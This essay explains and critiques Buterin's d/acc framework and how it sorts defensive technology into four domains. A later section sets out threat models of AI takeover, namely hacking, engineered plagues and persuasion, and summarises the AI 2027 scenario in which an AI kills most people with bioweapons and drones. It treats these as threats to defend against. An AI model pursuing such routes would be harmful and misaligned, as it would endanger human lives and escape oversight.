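# How d/acc sorts defensive technology: atoms, bits and the four domains

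## What d/acc is and what it means by defense

d/acc is a programme for technology that the programmer Vitalik Buterin proposed in November 2023. The idea is to speed up inventions that protect people, and among those to prefer the ones that spread power instead of gathering it in one place. The "d" stands for four words at once (defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential), and "acc" is short for acceleration. Air filters, vaccines that an ordinary hospital could make, phones that are hard to hack and tools for checking rumors all fall under it.

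Buterin is best known for Ethereum, which he created at 19. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, ranked it as the world's second most valuable blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company can rewrite it. Buterin had spent most of his adult life trying to build systems that work with nobody in charge, and this influences what he wants from defensive technology.

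### Where the idea came from

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for new enthusiasm about technology and the markets that produce it. Buterin (2023) responded a month later with the essay *My techno-optimism*, in which he agreed with much of the manifesto. His main evidence was a chart of life expectancy over the past century, where the dips from the two world wars are visible but small compared with the long-term rise. He thought that delaying technology by even a decade would do a great deal of harm.

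Buterin disagreed with Andreessen over whether speed is enough. He wrote that direction matters too, and that the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead in the right direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades of work by engineers, companies and governments worried about the climate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he described the picture he had drawn for the essay. A boy stands on a road with a bear behind him and a fork ahead, one branch leading to a bright castle and the other to a dark one. The boy cannot stay where he is, but he also has to choose his branch carefully.

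Events at the AI company OpenAI also shaped the essay. That same month, its board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to back down. Buterin saw this as an example of a fault in many plans for preventing disaster, which give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope the group will use it well. He had also run nine small social media polls asking whether people would rather have a single body control advanced AI with a ten-year lead or have everyone wait ten years. A majority chose the delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, but the results fitted his existing fear that somebody would build a tyranny to stop a dangerous technology, which worried him almost as much as the technology escaping control.

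Under d/acc, people who build things should keep building, and may make money at it, but should be much choosier about what they build. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, was among those that responded quickly, opening a programme for defensive projects. According to 80,000 Hours, the programme paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

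### Attack, defense and free government

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to protect, given the available technology. For example, if a cheap tool can cut any bicycle lock in seconds, the balance favors the thief, and owners can only guard their bicycles in person or hope the police help. If cutting an ordinary lock takes ten noisy minutes, the balance favors the owner, even if thieves are just as dishonest, because stealing is now harder relative to guarding.

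Buterin uses "attack" broadly, to mean anything people do against the interests of others that those others feel they must react to. Releasing a virus, hacking a bank account and running a campaign of lies all count. The direct benefit of easier defense is that fewer people die, and people destroy less and waste less time on conflict.

Buterin's more unusual claim is that free and open government survives better where defense is easy. His first example is Switzerland, where the provinces hold a great deal of power, referendums decide major questions, and people often do not know who their president is. He gives clever politics part of the credit for the country's survival among stronger neighbors, and the mountains much of the rest. He makes the same argument about Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose stateless peoples the political scientist James C. Scott described in *The Art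 of Not Being Governed*. His contrasting example is the Eurasian steppe, open grassland that does little to slow invaders and, in his view, has a history of very bad government. Islands also benefit from being easy to defend, since armies have more trouble reaching them than traders do.

In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that where attack is easy, everyone has reason to fear everyone else. He thinks the likely result is either a period of general war, which ends when the strongest party wins and rules the rest, or someone who steps forward as a protector and never steps down. Where people can easily protect themselves, a would-be protector has much less to offer them.

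The mechanism is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is thin. Buterin picks cases that fit and does not examine how people in the world's other mountainous regions were governed. Good defenses can also serve a local tyrant, as castles served feudal lords, and Buterin says he wants the Swiss kind of defense, not the feudal kind. The examples support a weaker claim, that easy defense removes one common reason for submitting to a strong ruler.

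Buterin's analogy between terrain and technology is most convincing in his smaller examples. If computers are harder to break into, governments have less need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. Good tools for blocking abuse and spotting scams reduce conflict over censorship. If vaccines arrive sooner, there is less need to pursue people who spread a disease. In each case, a tool reduces the need for a rule and someone to enforce it. He accepts that this approach has limits, and says nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear body armor.

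Buterin also had a practical reason to distrust the alternative, in which a community decides together whom to punish. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, which funds public projects by a formula that gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. In the fourth round, some of the largest sums went to Twitter influencers, whom part of the community considered harmful. For the next round, he proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's funding, and many in the community hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups find it far harder to respond to bad things than to reward good ones, which is why even democratic organisations tend to leave such decisions to a small board. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one dispute in one community, but it explains why defense appeals to him, since a defense such as a lock works without anyone having to agree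 on who deserves punishment.

### The older idea underneath

Buterin traces the core of d/acc to differential technology development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed it for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They used climate policy as their model, where the early arrival of low-emission technology reduces the harm from older technology. In the paper's first version, they defined the principle as "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". In other words, the protective invention should arrive before the dangerous one, whether by speeding up the first or delaying the second.

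Protective inventions come in three kinds, and *Differential Technology Development*, a paper Sandberg co-wrote, gives examples of each. Safety technologies change the risky thing itself, like the coded locks that the United States began to put on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Defensive technologies leave the risky thing mostly unchanged and shield people from it, as seat belts and airbags do. Substitutes do the same job with less danger, as when solar power replaces coal.

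An alternative to influencing when a dangerous technology arrives is to ban it. Sandberg reviewed many attempted bans, from margarine to blinding lasers. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide. They tended to fail when people had strong reasons to want the technology and could develop it cheaply and out of sight. No ban worked completely. If most inventions arrive sooner or later, people may still be able to influence their order. In Sandberg's best example, nothing obvious required vaccines to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that followed European ships.

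He adds a point about coordination that supports Buterin's case. Stopping a dangerous invention requires everyone capable of making it to hold back, and one mistaken or reckless group is enough to spoil the effort. A protective invention may need only one willing funder, even if all the others think it a waste of money. Speeding up protective inventions therefore requires much less central control than banning dangerous ones.

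The Oxford paper's claims became more modest over time. By December 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues described the approach as one lens among others and no substitute for wider governance of innovation. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), dropped the old name. In every version, the approach depends on someone being able to foresee or identify what a technology will do, and on someone being able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are "sometimes" possible.

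Buterin told effective altruists, members of the charitable movement where differential technology development first circulated, that d/acc is a re-branding of that idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values. The added weight matters in Sandberg's earliest precedent, the school of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period. Its followers taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make aggressive war impractical, and also wanted a social order that Sandberg calls authoritarian. They did well by the standard of differential technology development, but Buterin would also want to know who ends up governing the cities they defended.

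### Two tests

According to Buterin's 2025 essay, a technology counts as d/acc only if it shifts the balance toward defense without "handing over more power to centralized authorities".

The bicycle lock passes both. A camera on every street, wired to a police database, might prevent just as many thefts, but it fails the second test. Buterin's own example is more extreme, a hypothetical world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. His objection is that the center is often where the danger comes from. He cites the Covid pandemic, in which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and in which research that governments had funded may have been the origin of the virus. (The origin remains in dispute, and he says only "may".)

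An invention can also fail the first test but pass the second. A weapon that anyone can build at home spreads power widely but leaves everyone exposed, and if Buterin is right about the steppe, people who are exposed will eventually accept a ruler. This is why he treats the two tests as belonging together.

His example of a technology that passes both tests is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The holder of a digital passport can use one to show a website that she is a citizen of some country and has not already signed up, without revealing who she is. The site can then keep out fake accounts without anyone acquiring a list of names. The second test has also had practical consequences. Balvi, a grant-maker for work on airborne disease that began with a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, requires the projects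 it funds to be open source so that others can inspect and copy the results. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination while leaving people their freedom, an idea that comes close to combining both tests.

The word "defense" is the weak spot. When Big Think interviewed the economist Glen Weyl about d/acc, he asked, "Defensive of who, from what?" The magazine pointed out that people can promote surveillance, censorship and monopoly as defense. The second test catches most of those cases, but it helps less when two sides each sincerely see the other as the attacker.

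Buterin concedes part of this, writing that some technologies could fall on both sides and that the same technology may play different roles over different timescales. In his example, nuclear weapons favor offense, while nuclear power helps people flourish and is neutral between offense and defense. He compares the difficulty to arguments about freedom, where people disagree over whether high taxes reduce or increase it but still find the word useful.

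That reply is fair, but he chose a rather easy example. A bomb and a power station are different objects, so a funder can support one without the other. Encryption is a harder case because the same program protects both dissidents and blackmailers. Sandberg lists it among the technologies whose overall effect is unsettled or deeply contested, whereas Buterin puts cryptography near the center of his defensive programme. Sandberg also gives an example of how badly experts can misjudge a technology. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger lies in a technology's defining feature, when improvement comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. We can therefore use the tests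 to classify some inventions confidently, but others only provisionally.

Buterin divides defensive technologies into four domains. Physical resilience keeps people alive when supplies fail, and biodefense protects them from pathogens. Cyberdefense applies when reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, and information defense applies to disputes in which they can't.

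## The four domains as Buterin drew them

Buterin sets out the division in one short paragraph of his 2023 essay. He starts from kinds of technology rather than a list of dangers. Defensive technology, "like other technology", falls into a world of atoms and a world of bits. He then splits the world of atoms by size, and the world of bits by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is.

### The three cuts

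The distinction between atoms and bits separates bodies, buildings, food and power lines from computers and whatever people read, sign or say through them. Buterin does not argue for this distinction and seems to assume his readers already use it.

Within atoms, the large-scale ("macro") half covers what people usually mean by defense, along with infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. The small-scale ("micro") half covers biology now and will include nanotechnology later.

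Buterin's heading for the large-scale half is "Macro physical defense", but most of what he puts under it concerns resilience. He thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure even more than they underrate missile shields. Most deaths in a nuclear war, he argues, would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation. He also points to Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion. Tools for living without long supply chains also appeal to him because they are unlikely to be useful for attack. He includes settlements on other planets, partly because settlers would have to invent self-sufficient ways of living that would also work on Earth.

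In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin asked whether someone could build "the Starlink of electricity", with independent solar power for every home and village, and then do the same for food. He also wondered about vaccines, although they belong to bio defense, the other domain in the world of atoms.

Weapons fit the definition of the large-scale half, but Buterin is uneasy about them. He told the same interviewer that Ukraine, which has no real navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and that making every island impossible to attack might be a good thing. But he worried, with Gaza in mind, that people who start building weapons because of one war cannot know what the next war will be.

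Buterin writes much more about biodefense. He expects more pandemics because cities are denser, people fly more, factory farms breed new strains of influenza, and genetic engineering keeps getting easier. He lists nine kinds of project that his grant-maker Balvi has funded, from research on germ-killing ultraviolet light to masks. His goal is a system that detects a new outbreak automatically and gives people around the world a vaccine or other preventive within a month. They could take it themselves as a nose spray.

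Buterin sorts defense in the world of bits by how hard it is to agree "in principle" on who the attacker is. If someone breaks into a wallet (the program that holds the keys to a person's cryptocurrency) or floods a website with junk traffic until it stops working, reasonable people will agree that this is an attack, so the case belongs to cyberdefense. If someone spreads a claim that others consider false, people may disagree about whether anyone is attacking, and the case belongs to information defense. Hackers often stay anonymous, but hacking still falls under cyberdefense because people can agree that whoever did it is the attacker.

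Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this last distinction was "possibly" unique to himself, and he gave better reasons for it than for the other two. In cyberdefense, engineers can often prove mathematically that a defense works as intended. Nobody can do that for a rumor, so the usual solution is to let some authority decide what is true. He distrusts that solution because people have often called something misinformation and turned out to be wrong. He says Bitcoin maximalists, who accept no cryptocurrency but Bitcoin, would happily call Ethereum a scam and him a scammer. He therefore wants information defenses that work without deciding in advance whose judgment counts.

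Because people agree that flooding a website is wrong, Buterin can treat designing a better captcha as a purely technical problem. Websites make visitors click on pictures of fire hydrants to keep out automated traffic, and they do this most to people who use privacy software or live in countries that rich countries distrust. Buterin would replace the pictures with a zero-knowledge proof, much like the one for digital passports. It gives the site the same anonymous identifier each time a visitor runs the program, so she can return as often as she likes but cannot pretend to be a thousand people.

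In his 2023 essay, Buterin describes information defense as more collective than cyber defense. A person can make her own phone safer by installing a hardened operating system, but to find out whether an investment is a fraud, she needs the knowledge of many other people. His favorite example is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that attaches a correction to a post when users who normally disagree find the correction helpful.

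| Domain | Place in the scheme | Main threats | Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical resilience | Atoms, large scale | War, broken supply chains | Missile shields, satellite internet, local solar power and food, settlements on other planets |
| Biodefense | Atoms, small scale | Natural and engineered pathogens, later nanotechnology | Air filters, ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines, masks |
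| Cyberdefense | Bits, attacker easy to agree on | Hacking, floods of junk traffic | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, zero-knowledge proofs, blockchains |
| Information defense | Bits, attacker in dispute | Misinformation, deepfakes, scams | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

### Cases that fit badly

Buterin acknowledges that some examples don't fit the scheme neatly, such as software that warns people about scams. The MetaMask wallet, for instance, keeps a list of known scam websites and blocks users from visiting them. Buterin calls this "an intermediate case", because deciding what counts as a scam is less subjective than judging a political controversy but more subjective than spotting a hacker.

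By 2024, Buterin had stopped treating scams as a separate case. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he put scams and fraud under information defense, alongside misinformation and deepfakes. But some of the tools he praised there do not require anyone to decide what a scam is. Rabby, another wallet, warns users when they send money to an address they have never dealt with or open an application that few other people have used. It also simulates a transaction and shows the likely result before the user agrees to it. These checks point out what is unusual and leave the judgment to the user, which may be why they are hard to place in either of the two domains.

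Buterin has more trouble fitting tools that help people agree into defense. Pol.is, for example, uses an algorithm similar to the one behind Community Notes to look for statements that groups with opposing views can both support. He admits that readers could justly accuse him of "shoehorning" such tools in. Defense is supposed to protect well-meaning people from badly intentioned ones, or sometimes from nature, whereas pol.is helps well-meaning people deal with each other. He suggests "democracy acceleration" as a more accurate name.

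His example from Ethereum has the same problem. In 2016 and 2017, the community faced several divisive decisions, including whether to release money stuck in a faulty wallet. A polling tool called Carbonvote helped developers see what people wanted, but it weighted votes by how much of the currency each voter held, so a few rich holders dominated the result. Buterin wants a better version that uses several signs of membership in the community. Such a tool might well improve decisions, but it is hard to say whom it would protect people from.

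Buterin has also classified prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, differently over time. In 2023, he listed them under information defense and praised one that helped readers follow the fight over Sam Altman's job at OpenAI. Looking back in his 2025 essay, he grouped them with pol.is as "progressive" social technology that helps communities judge well even when nobody is attacking.

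### The "survive vs thrive" axis

Buterin's 2025 essay tries to give these tools a proper place by adding another axis, labeled "survive vs thrive", to his chart of the domains. A technology stays in its domain but can now also be placed closer to protection or to progress. Buterin had decided that defense was not enough, because people also need some idea of what to do with their safety. His 2023 essay contained hopeful proposals, such as closer links between human brains and computers, but he thought they had little connection to the argument about defense.

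Buterin claims that the same science and tools tend to serve both ends. Solar power and batteries are his clearest case, since they support economic growth in ordinary times and can keep a village's lights on when the grid fails. Community Notes and pol.is are a looser example because they are separate tools built on similar ideas. Community Notes is designed for places where many users are hostile, and pol.is for places where most people are willing to cooperate. Zero-knowledge proofs and related methods protect privacy, and people who trust that protection may share more data with scientists.

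The medical pairs are more speculative. Some researchers think that virus remaining in the body helps explain Long Covid, and there are signs that it may also contribute to Alzheimer's disease. If so, Buterin writes, clearing viruses from every kind of tissue might be key to solving aging. That would be an enormous benefit from pandemic research, but the explanation of Long Covid is unsettled and the link to Alzheimer's is tentative.

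The new axis solves the problem with pol.is, which no longer has to be classified as a defense. It also makes the programme less selective, because protecting nobody is no longer a reason to exclude an invention at the "thrive" end.

Buterin also describes how the domains depend on each other. Much biological research needs personal data, for instance, which people will share more readily if they can be sure it will serve only one purpose. He illustrates this dependence with a story set in 2042, in which the tools for biodefense work because other people have already built the cyberdefense and the information defense. Prediction markets give a 60% chance that a new virus will cause at least 10,000 cases. Pocket air testers receive a software update to recognize the virus, and an AI assistant directs a man with an immune condition to restaurants with clean air. The assistant uses data from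 thousands of devices, and cryptography keeps anyone from using that data to track their owners. The outbreak ends after two months, without a lockdown.

### How event organizers and investors sorted the field

In November 2024, Devcon, the main conference for Ethereum developers, held a day of d/acc talks in Bangkok. Buterin wrote afterward that the speakers came from all the pillars of d/acc, which he listed as "bio, physical, cyber, info defense, plus neurotech". Neurotechnology covers devices that read or influence the brain. In 2023, he had discussed these devices separately from the four domains, as a way for people to keep up with superintelligent machines and avoid becoming their pets. By 2025, he was also describing brain-computer links as information defense, because they might let people communicate their thoughts and intentions in more detail.

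A device that reads thoughts is very different from a tool that blocks scam websites, and it gives attackers a new target. Buterin acknowledged the risk when he told 80,000 Hours that closed-source brain interfaces felt especially dangerous, and asked whether people would want companies such as Microsoft, Google or Huawei to upload their minds.

The organizers used yet another list. Devcon's *Neurotech* (2024), the programme entry for one of the talks, gives six themes for the day: crypto security, public epistemics, bio defense, neurotech and longevity, decentralized AI, and physical resilience. "Public epistemics" is close to information defense, and "crypto security" sounds like the part of cyberdefense that an Ethereum audience would care about most.

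Decentralized AI is the real addition. Devcon's *Open + Decentralized AI* lists a ten-minute slot for it in the late afternoon. In his 2025 essay, Buterin left it out of his summary of the pillars and complained that many people excited about decentralized AI pay too little attention to defense. By his standards, they had taken up d/acc's aim of spreading power while neglecting its aim of protecting people.

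A five-day gathering earlier that month followed the scheme less closely. Alt+’24 (2024) advertised talks on how d/acc applied to "Decentralized AI, Neurotech, Crypto, Bio-defense, Socio-Economics, and more". Biodefense is the only one of the four domains listed by name. Physical infrastructure is not mentioned, though "more" may have included it.

Investors at Entrepreneur First, the start-up incubator, sorted defensive technology by threat. Clifford (2024), in *Introducing def/acc at EF*, described the aim as protection from "everything from pandemics and cybercrime to powerful AI and nuclear war". Microsoft, which offered the start-ups access to AI models, gave almost the same list. Founders can use this list more easily than Buterin's chart, since a company usually begins with a problem. The list also names AI as a separate threat, whereas Buterin treats AI as something that could attack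 through any of the domains or help to defend them.

Some of the questions Clifford wanted founders to work on would fit easily into Buterin's chart. He asked how to detect or limit the next pandemic. He also asked how to preserve a shared sense of reality in a hostile information environment, and suggested "Community notes for everything" as a possible answer. Others would not fit, such as his question about what would make a world with billions of AI agents go well, which could involve almost any kind of technology.

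Clifford and Buterin also differ in their values. Clifford wrote that a recent book about nuclear war would have ended happily after a few pages if the world had better missile defense, while Buterin thinks local food and energy deserve more attention than missile shields. Clifford also asked what tools governments will need against terrorists with powerful cyberweapons. Buterin would want to know what else a government could do with those tools. Clifford quotes Buterin with approval, but his definition of "def/acc" doesn't include keeping power spread out, so the incubator adopted the first of Buterin's two tests without the second.

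### AI takeover and the missing domain

In the 2025 essay, Buterin used the domains for a new purpose, to consider how an AI might take over the world. He gave three routes. The AI could hack people's computers, which calls for cyberdefense; create a "super-plague", which calls for biodefense; or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, which calls for information defense.

Buterin leaves out physical resilience and does not say why. Perhaps he was thinking only about how an AI would gain control, and saw stored food and local power as ways to survive the aftermath. The omission is also consistent with his writing in 2023, when he wrote only three short paragraphs about the domain, far less than he wrote about biodefense or cyberdefense.

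Buterin returned to the subject six months later in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, includes one version of the future in which an AI kills nearly everyone. In 2030, the AI quietly spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are.

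He begins with biology. He estimates that better indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people at once by a further factor of 3, and strengthening their immune systems by another factor of 1.5. Together, the three measures would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. The figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well when the others are in place.

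Even if the figures are right, those defenses have to survive other kinds of attack. *My response to AI 2027* names three conditions for this. Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack all the defenses and shut them down at once. It also must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

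The second and third conditions match cyberdefense and information defense. The first fits less neatly because Buterin describes physical security as "incl bio and anti-drone". This recombines the two halves of atoms and shifts the emphasis from keeping people fed to deciding who commands the guards. He also concedes that his biological measures would not stop the mosquito-sized killer drones that the scenario expects from 2029. Such a drone is hard to classify by size, because it is a weapon but is closer in scale to a disease-carrying insect. He answers that drones could not produce the same sudden, complete victory, and that it is easier to see how people would defend against them.

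A more recent list appears in *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), where Buterin argues with Alexander about whether worried employees should leave the leading AI companies. He describes people who expect AI to bring "massive cybersecurity, physical security, political and biosecurity challenges" very soon. Physical security is on the list, and "political" stands roughly where information defense might have been, though it covers much more than false claims and scams, including who governs and whether anyone can remove them. Buterin is summarizing what other people believe, so the list shouldn't be read as a revision of his scheme.

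### Reasons he gives and reasons he leaves out

Buterin bases his main argument for grouping such different work under one name on the day at Devcon, where he reported that people from very different fields became interested in each other's work. He contrasted this with the long operas he had to watch at school, which he knew he was supposed to appreciate but found boring. In his view, the event's success "alone shows the value of the idea".

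That is a reason to have a shared name, but it offers little help in deciding where to draw the lines between domains. The evidence is also only Buterin's impression of an event about his own idea, at a conference for the technology he created, and the people who came had already shown some interest in it. It would be more persuasive if a vaccine researcher and a cryptographer who met there had later built something together.

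Buterin does not explain why his scheme separates atoms from bits first, or why it then divides atoms by size. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, offered one possible reason for the first division. Engineers can change the code when a machine finds a weakness in another machine, he said, but nobody can rewrite everyone's genes when it finds one in the human body, so doctors have to work indirectly, with vaccines for example. Defense might therefore be easier for bits than for atoms. Buterin did not adopt this as the basis for his scheme. He replied that people need machines to protect them as part of the software they use to deal with the world, such as crypto wallets. Wiblin's suggestion also fits information defense poorly, because propaganda travels through computers but exploits weaknesses in people.

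A simpler explanation is that the domains follow Buterin's own work. Near the start of the 2023 essay, Buterin says he will describe the worldview behind his work on cryptography and social technology and his interest in other areas of science. He already funded research on airborne disease, built cryptographic systems, and had published a long review of Community Notes a few months earlier. This work covers three of the four domains. He describes the fourth, physical resilience, most briefly and later leaves it out of his list of takeover routes.

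This would not make the scheme wrong, since people often classify best what they know well. But it does suggest treating the four domains as a list of where he saw useful work, not a complete list of what people need to defend, and he never claims that it is complete. He also expects others to adapt it to their own purposes. He told 80,000 Hours that when he publishes a post about what Ethereum developers should do, perhaps 10% of the response is a change in behavior, and the other 90% is people finding new ways to describe what they were already doing.

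## Whether the division holds together as a theory

A classification can put one thing in two categories or leave something out of all of them. Even if it does neither, it can still be useless, like shelving library books by weight. A list of promising projects doesn't need exact boundaries between categories, but Buterin also makes claims about whole domains, such as that a strong one can make up for a weak one, and those claims depend on what each domain includes.

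### A different question on each branch

Buterin divides atoms by size but bits by whether people agree on who the attacker is. Using a different question for each branch is a flaw if the question asked of one matters just as much for the other. Otherwise it can be reasonable, as when a doctor asks different questions about a bleeding patient than about one with a fever.

Agreement about who the attacker is matters in the world of atoms too. In his 2025 essay, Buterin writes that compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates during Covid caused a political backlash that may last decades. Supporters saw the mandates as protection, while many opponents felt the government was attacking them. A dispute like that would put a case under information defense in the world of bits, but Buterin has no place for it in the world of atoms, because he doesn't ask there whether people agree about the attacker.

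Size seems to be a stand-in for whether a threat can copy itself. Pathogens are hard to deal with mainly because they replicate and spread from person to person. Sarin molecules are far smaller than any virus, so by size sarin belongs with biodefense, but it passes through particle filters that catch viruses, and doctors have no chain of infection to break. A computer worm has no physical size, but it spreads between machines much as influenza spreads between people, and catching it early is valuable for the same reason. If Buterin had sorted threats by whether they can copy themselves, he would have grouped the worm with the virus and sarin with the bomb.

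The division covers almost any technology, since almost all involve atoms or bits, but people may also need protections that are not technologies. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that some of civilization's biggest advances, such as voting and civil rights, were social inventions. Buterin has himself proposed making the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over liable for any resulting catastrophe, so that they have a reason to secure the equipment beforehand. He expects this to improve both computer systems and biological facilities. The proposal might do more for defense than many gadgets, but it is a legal rule and does not clearly belong to any of the four domains.

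People can also use only parts of the scheme. When Gitcoin began mapping d/acc projects, it kept the atoms/bits distinction and the "survive vs thrive" axis but left out the distinctions based on size and agreement. It was more worried that nobody had checked which projects deliver the defense they promise.

### Who attacked, and whether anyone did

Buterin's rule for dividing bits is easy to misread because "who is the attacker?" can mean two things. People may agree that an attack took place without knowing who did it, or they may know who did something but disagree about whether it was an attack.

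An engineered plague could easily leave people in the first position. Buterin described to 80,000 Hours a worst case in which someone releases a virus that kills 45% of the people it infects and is slow to cause symptoms, so it reaches every major city before anyone realizes what is going on. Hardly anyone would defend the release, but investigators might never find out who was responsible. The opposite happens when a politician posts a disputed claim under his own name, because everyone knows who posted it but they argue about whether he is lying, mistaken or right.

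Better laboratory work or computer forensics may identify a culprit, but it will not settle an argument about what counts as an attack. That takes a procedure both sides can accept, which Buterin hopes Community Notes can provide. His distinction between cyberdefense and information defense depends only on whether people agree about what counts as an attack.

### Five cases

The table sorts five threats by the properties Buterin uses and by two he leaves out: what the attack harms and whether anyone knows who carried it out.

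| Case | How the attack travels | Main harm | Do people agree it is an attack? | Is the culprit known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware in a hospital | Bits | Patients | Yes | Often not |
| Order for dangerous DNA | Bits, then atoms | Bodies | Often unclear when the order arrives | The customer gives a name, perhaps a false one |
| Cloned-voice scam | Bits | Savings | Yes, once someone exposes it | Rarely |
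| Cut undersea cable | Atoms | Communications | Often not | Often the ship, but not the intention |
| Drone swarm | Atoms, guided by bits | Bodies and buildings | Yes, though each side may blame the other | Often |

A threat that fits neatly into one domain may need defenses from another. Ransomware, which scrambles files until the owner pays, falls under cyberdefense by both of Buterin's questions, because it attacks computers and reasonable people agree that it is an attack. But when it hits a hospital, it also harms patients, because staff lose their records and postpone operations. Secure software and offline backups will help, and so will physical resilience measures such as paper forms, spare equipment and a neighboring hospital that can take the ambulances.

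Companies that make DNA for laboratories can screen each order against a list of sequences from dangerous organisms, and refuse or investigate a match. The screening tool is software, but its purpose is to keep someone from building a pathogen. Buterin would presumably call it biodefense, which would classify it by the threat it addresses instead of by what it is made of, though he doesn't say which criterion to use.

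The companies also have to judge whether a customer's explanation is believable, because a vaccine researcher and a poisoner might order the same sequence and a match alone doesn't identify an attack. That is closer to spotting a scam than to filtering air. The list of dangerous sequences also has to be protected, since it would be useful to a poisoner. Cryptographers have designed screening systems that hide both the list and the order, so a good defense against pathogens may depend on cyberdefense as well.

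In a cloned-voice scam, a caller uses AI to imitate a man's daughter and begs him for money. Once the family finds out, nobody disputes that it was an attack, so by Buterin's rule it belongs to cyberdefense, yet he lists fraud and deepfakes under information defense. The father could not recognize the attack while it was happening, which is a different problem from informed people disagreeing about whether it was one. A secret family password or a call back to the daughter's own number would solve his problem without anyone having to decide what is true in general.

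A much larger theft blurs the same border. Schneier (2025), in *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency*, quotes an analysis of the attack on the exchange Bybit. The exchange kept the money in an offline wallet, and several people had to approve any payment from it. The thieves manipulated what these signers saw on their screens, and the signers approved the transfer. The thieves found no flaw in the program that enforced the approval rule. This was clearly hacking, but it worked by deceiving people. A correct mathematical proof that the wallet's program followed its rules would not have prevented the theft.

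An undersea cable is a large physical object, so its protection belongs to physical resilience, even though a break mostly disrupts communication. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that there are roughly 150 to 200 cable faults a year, most of them caused by fishing gear and ships' anchors. In the Baltic Sea, investigators have several times identified the ship whose anchor damaged a cable without publicly settling whether the crew did it deliberately. Buterin defines information defense by disputes over whether anyone attacked, but those disputes also arise over cables. Spare cables, satellite links and repair ships work equally well after sabotage or an accident, but a government that wants to punish someone needs to know which it was.

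A drone swarm is a weapon, so it also falls in the large-scale half of atoms, but defenders can jam its radio links or hack its software as well as shoot at it. None of the domain borders addresses whether the swarm's owner is defending or attacking, and the hardware can be the same in either case. Buterin admired the cheap naval drones that Ukraine used against Russian warships, and the same drones could sink merchant ships in a neutral harbor.

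The domains therefore overlap when used to sort threats, but they work better for sorting tools. An air filter, a hardened phone and a village battery each clearly belong mainly to one domain, and the hard cases usually need tools from several domains at once. Sorting tools is also practical, because people who know how to test an air filter seldom know how to test a phone.

### Telling defense from offense

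The drone problem is an old one in the study of war. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined how steps one country takes to protect itself can make its neighbors less safe, so they arm in response. He thought the danger depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether anyone can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones.

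To judge whether attack or defense has the advantage, Jervis suggested asking whether it costs more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. He also asked whether a country, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to wait.

There are four possible worlds, depending on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether the two can be told apart. The most dangerous is one where attack has the advantage and preparing for it looks the same as preparing for defense. Every country then has reason to strike first, and none can prove that its intentions are peaceful. If attack has the advantage but is recognizable, a peaceful country can choose visibly defensive forces and will get some warning when a neighbor chooses offensive ones. If defense has the advantage but looks the same as offense, countries still frighten each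 other, though they have less reason to act on that fear. The safest world is one where defense has the advantage and is recognizable.

Buterin uses the offense-defense balance to describe whether attack or defense has the advantage, but he says little about whether others can recognize a tool as defensive. He comes closer in his 2025 essay, where he wants tools that are naturally better for building and protecting than for destroying. Neighbors have no reason to fear a tool that is useless for attack, and the air filter is a very good example.

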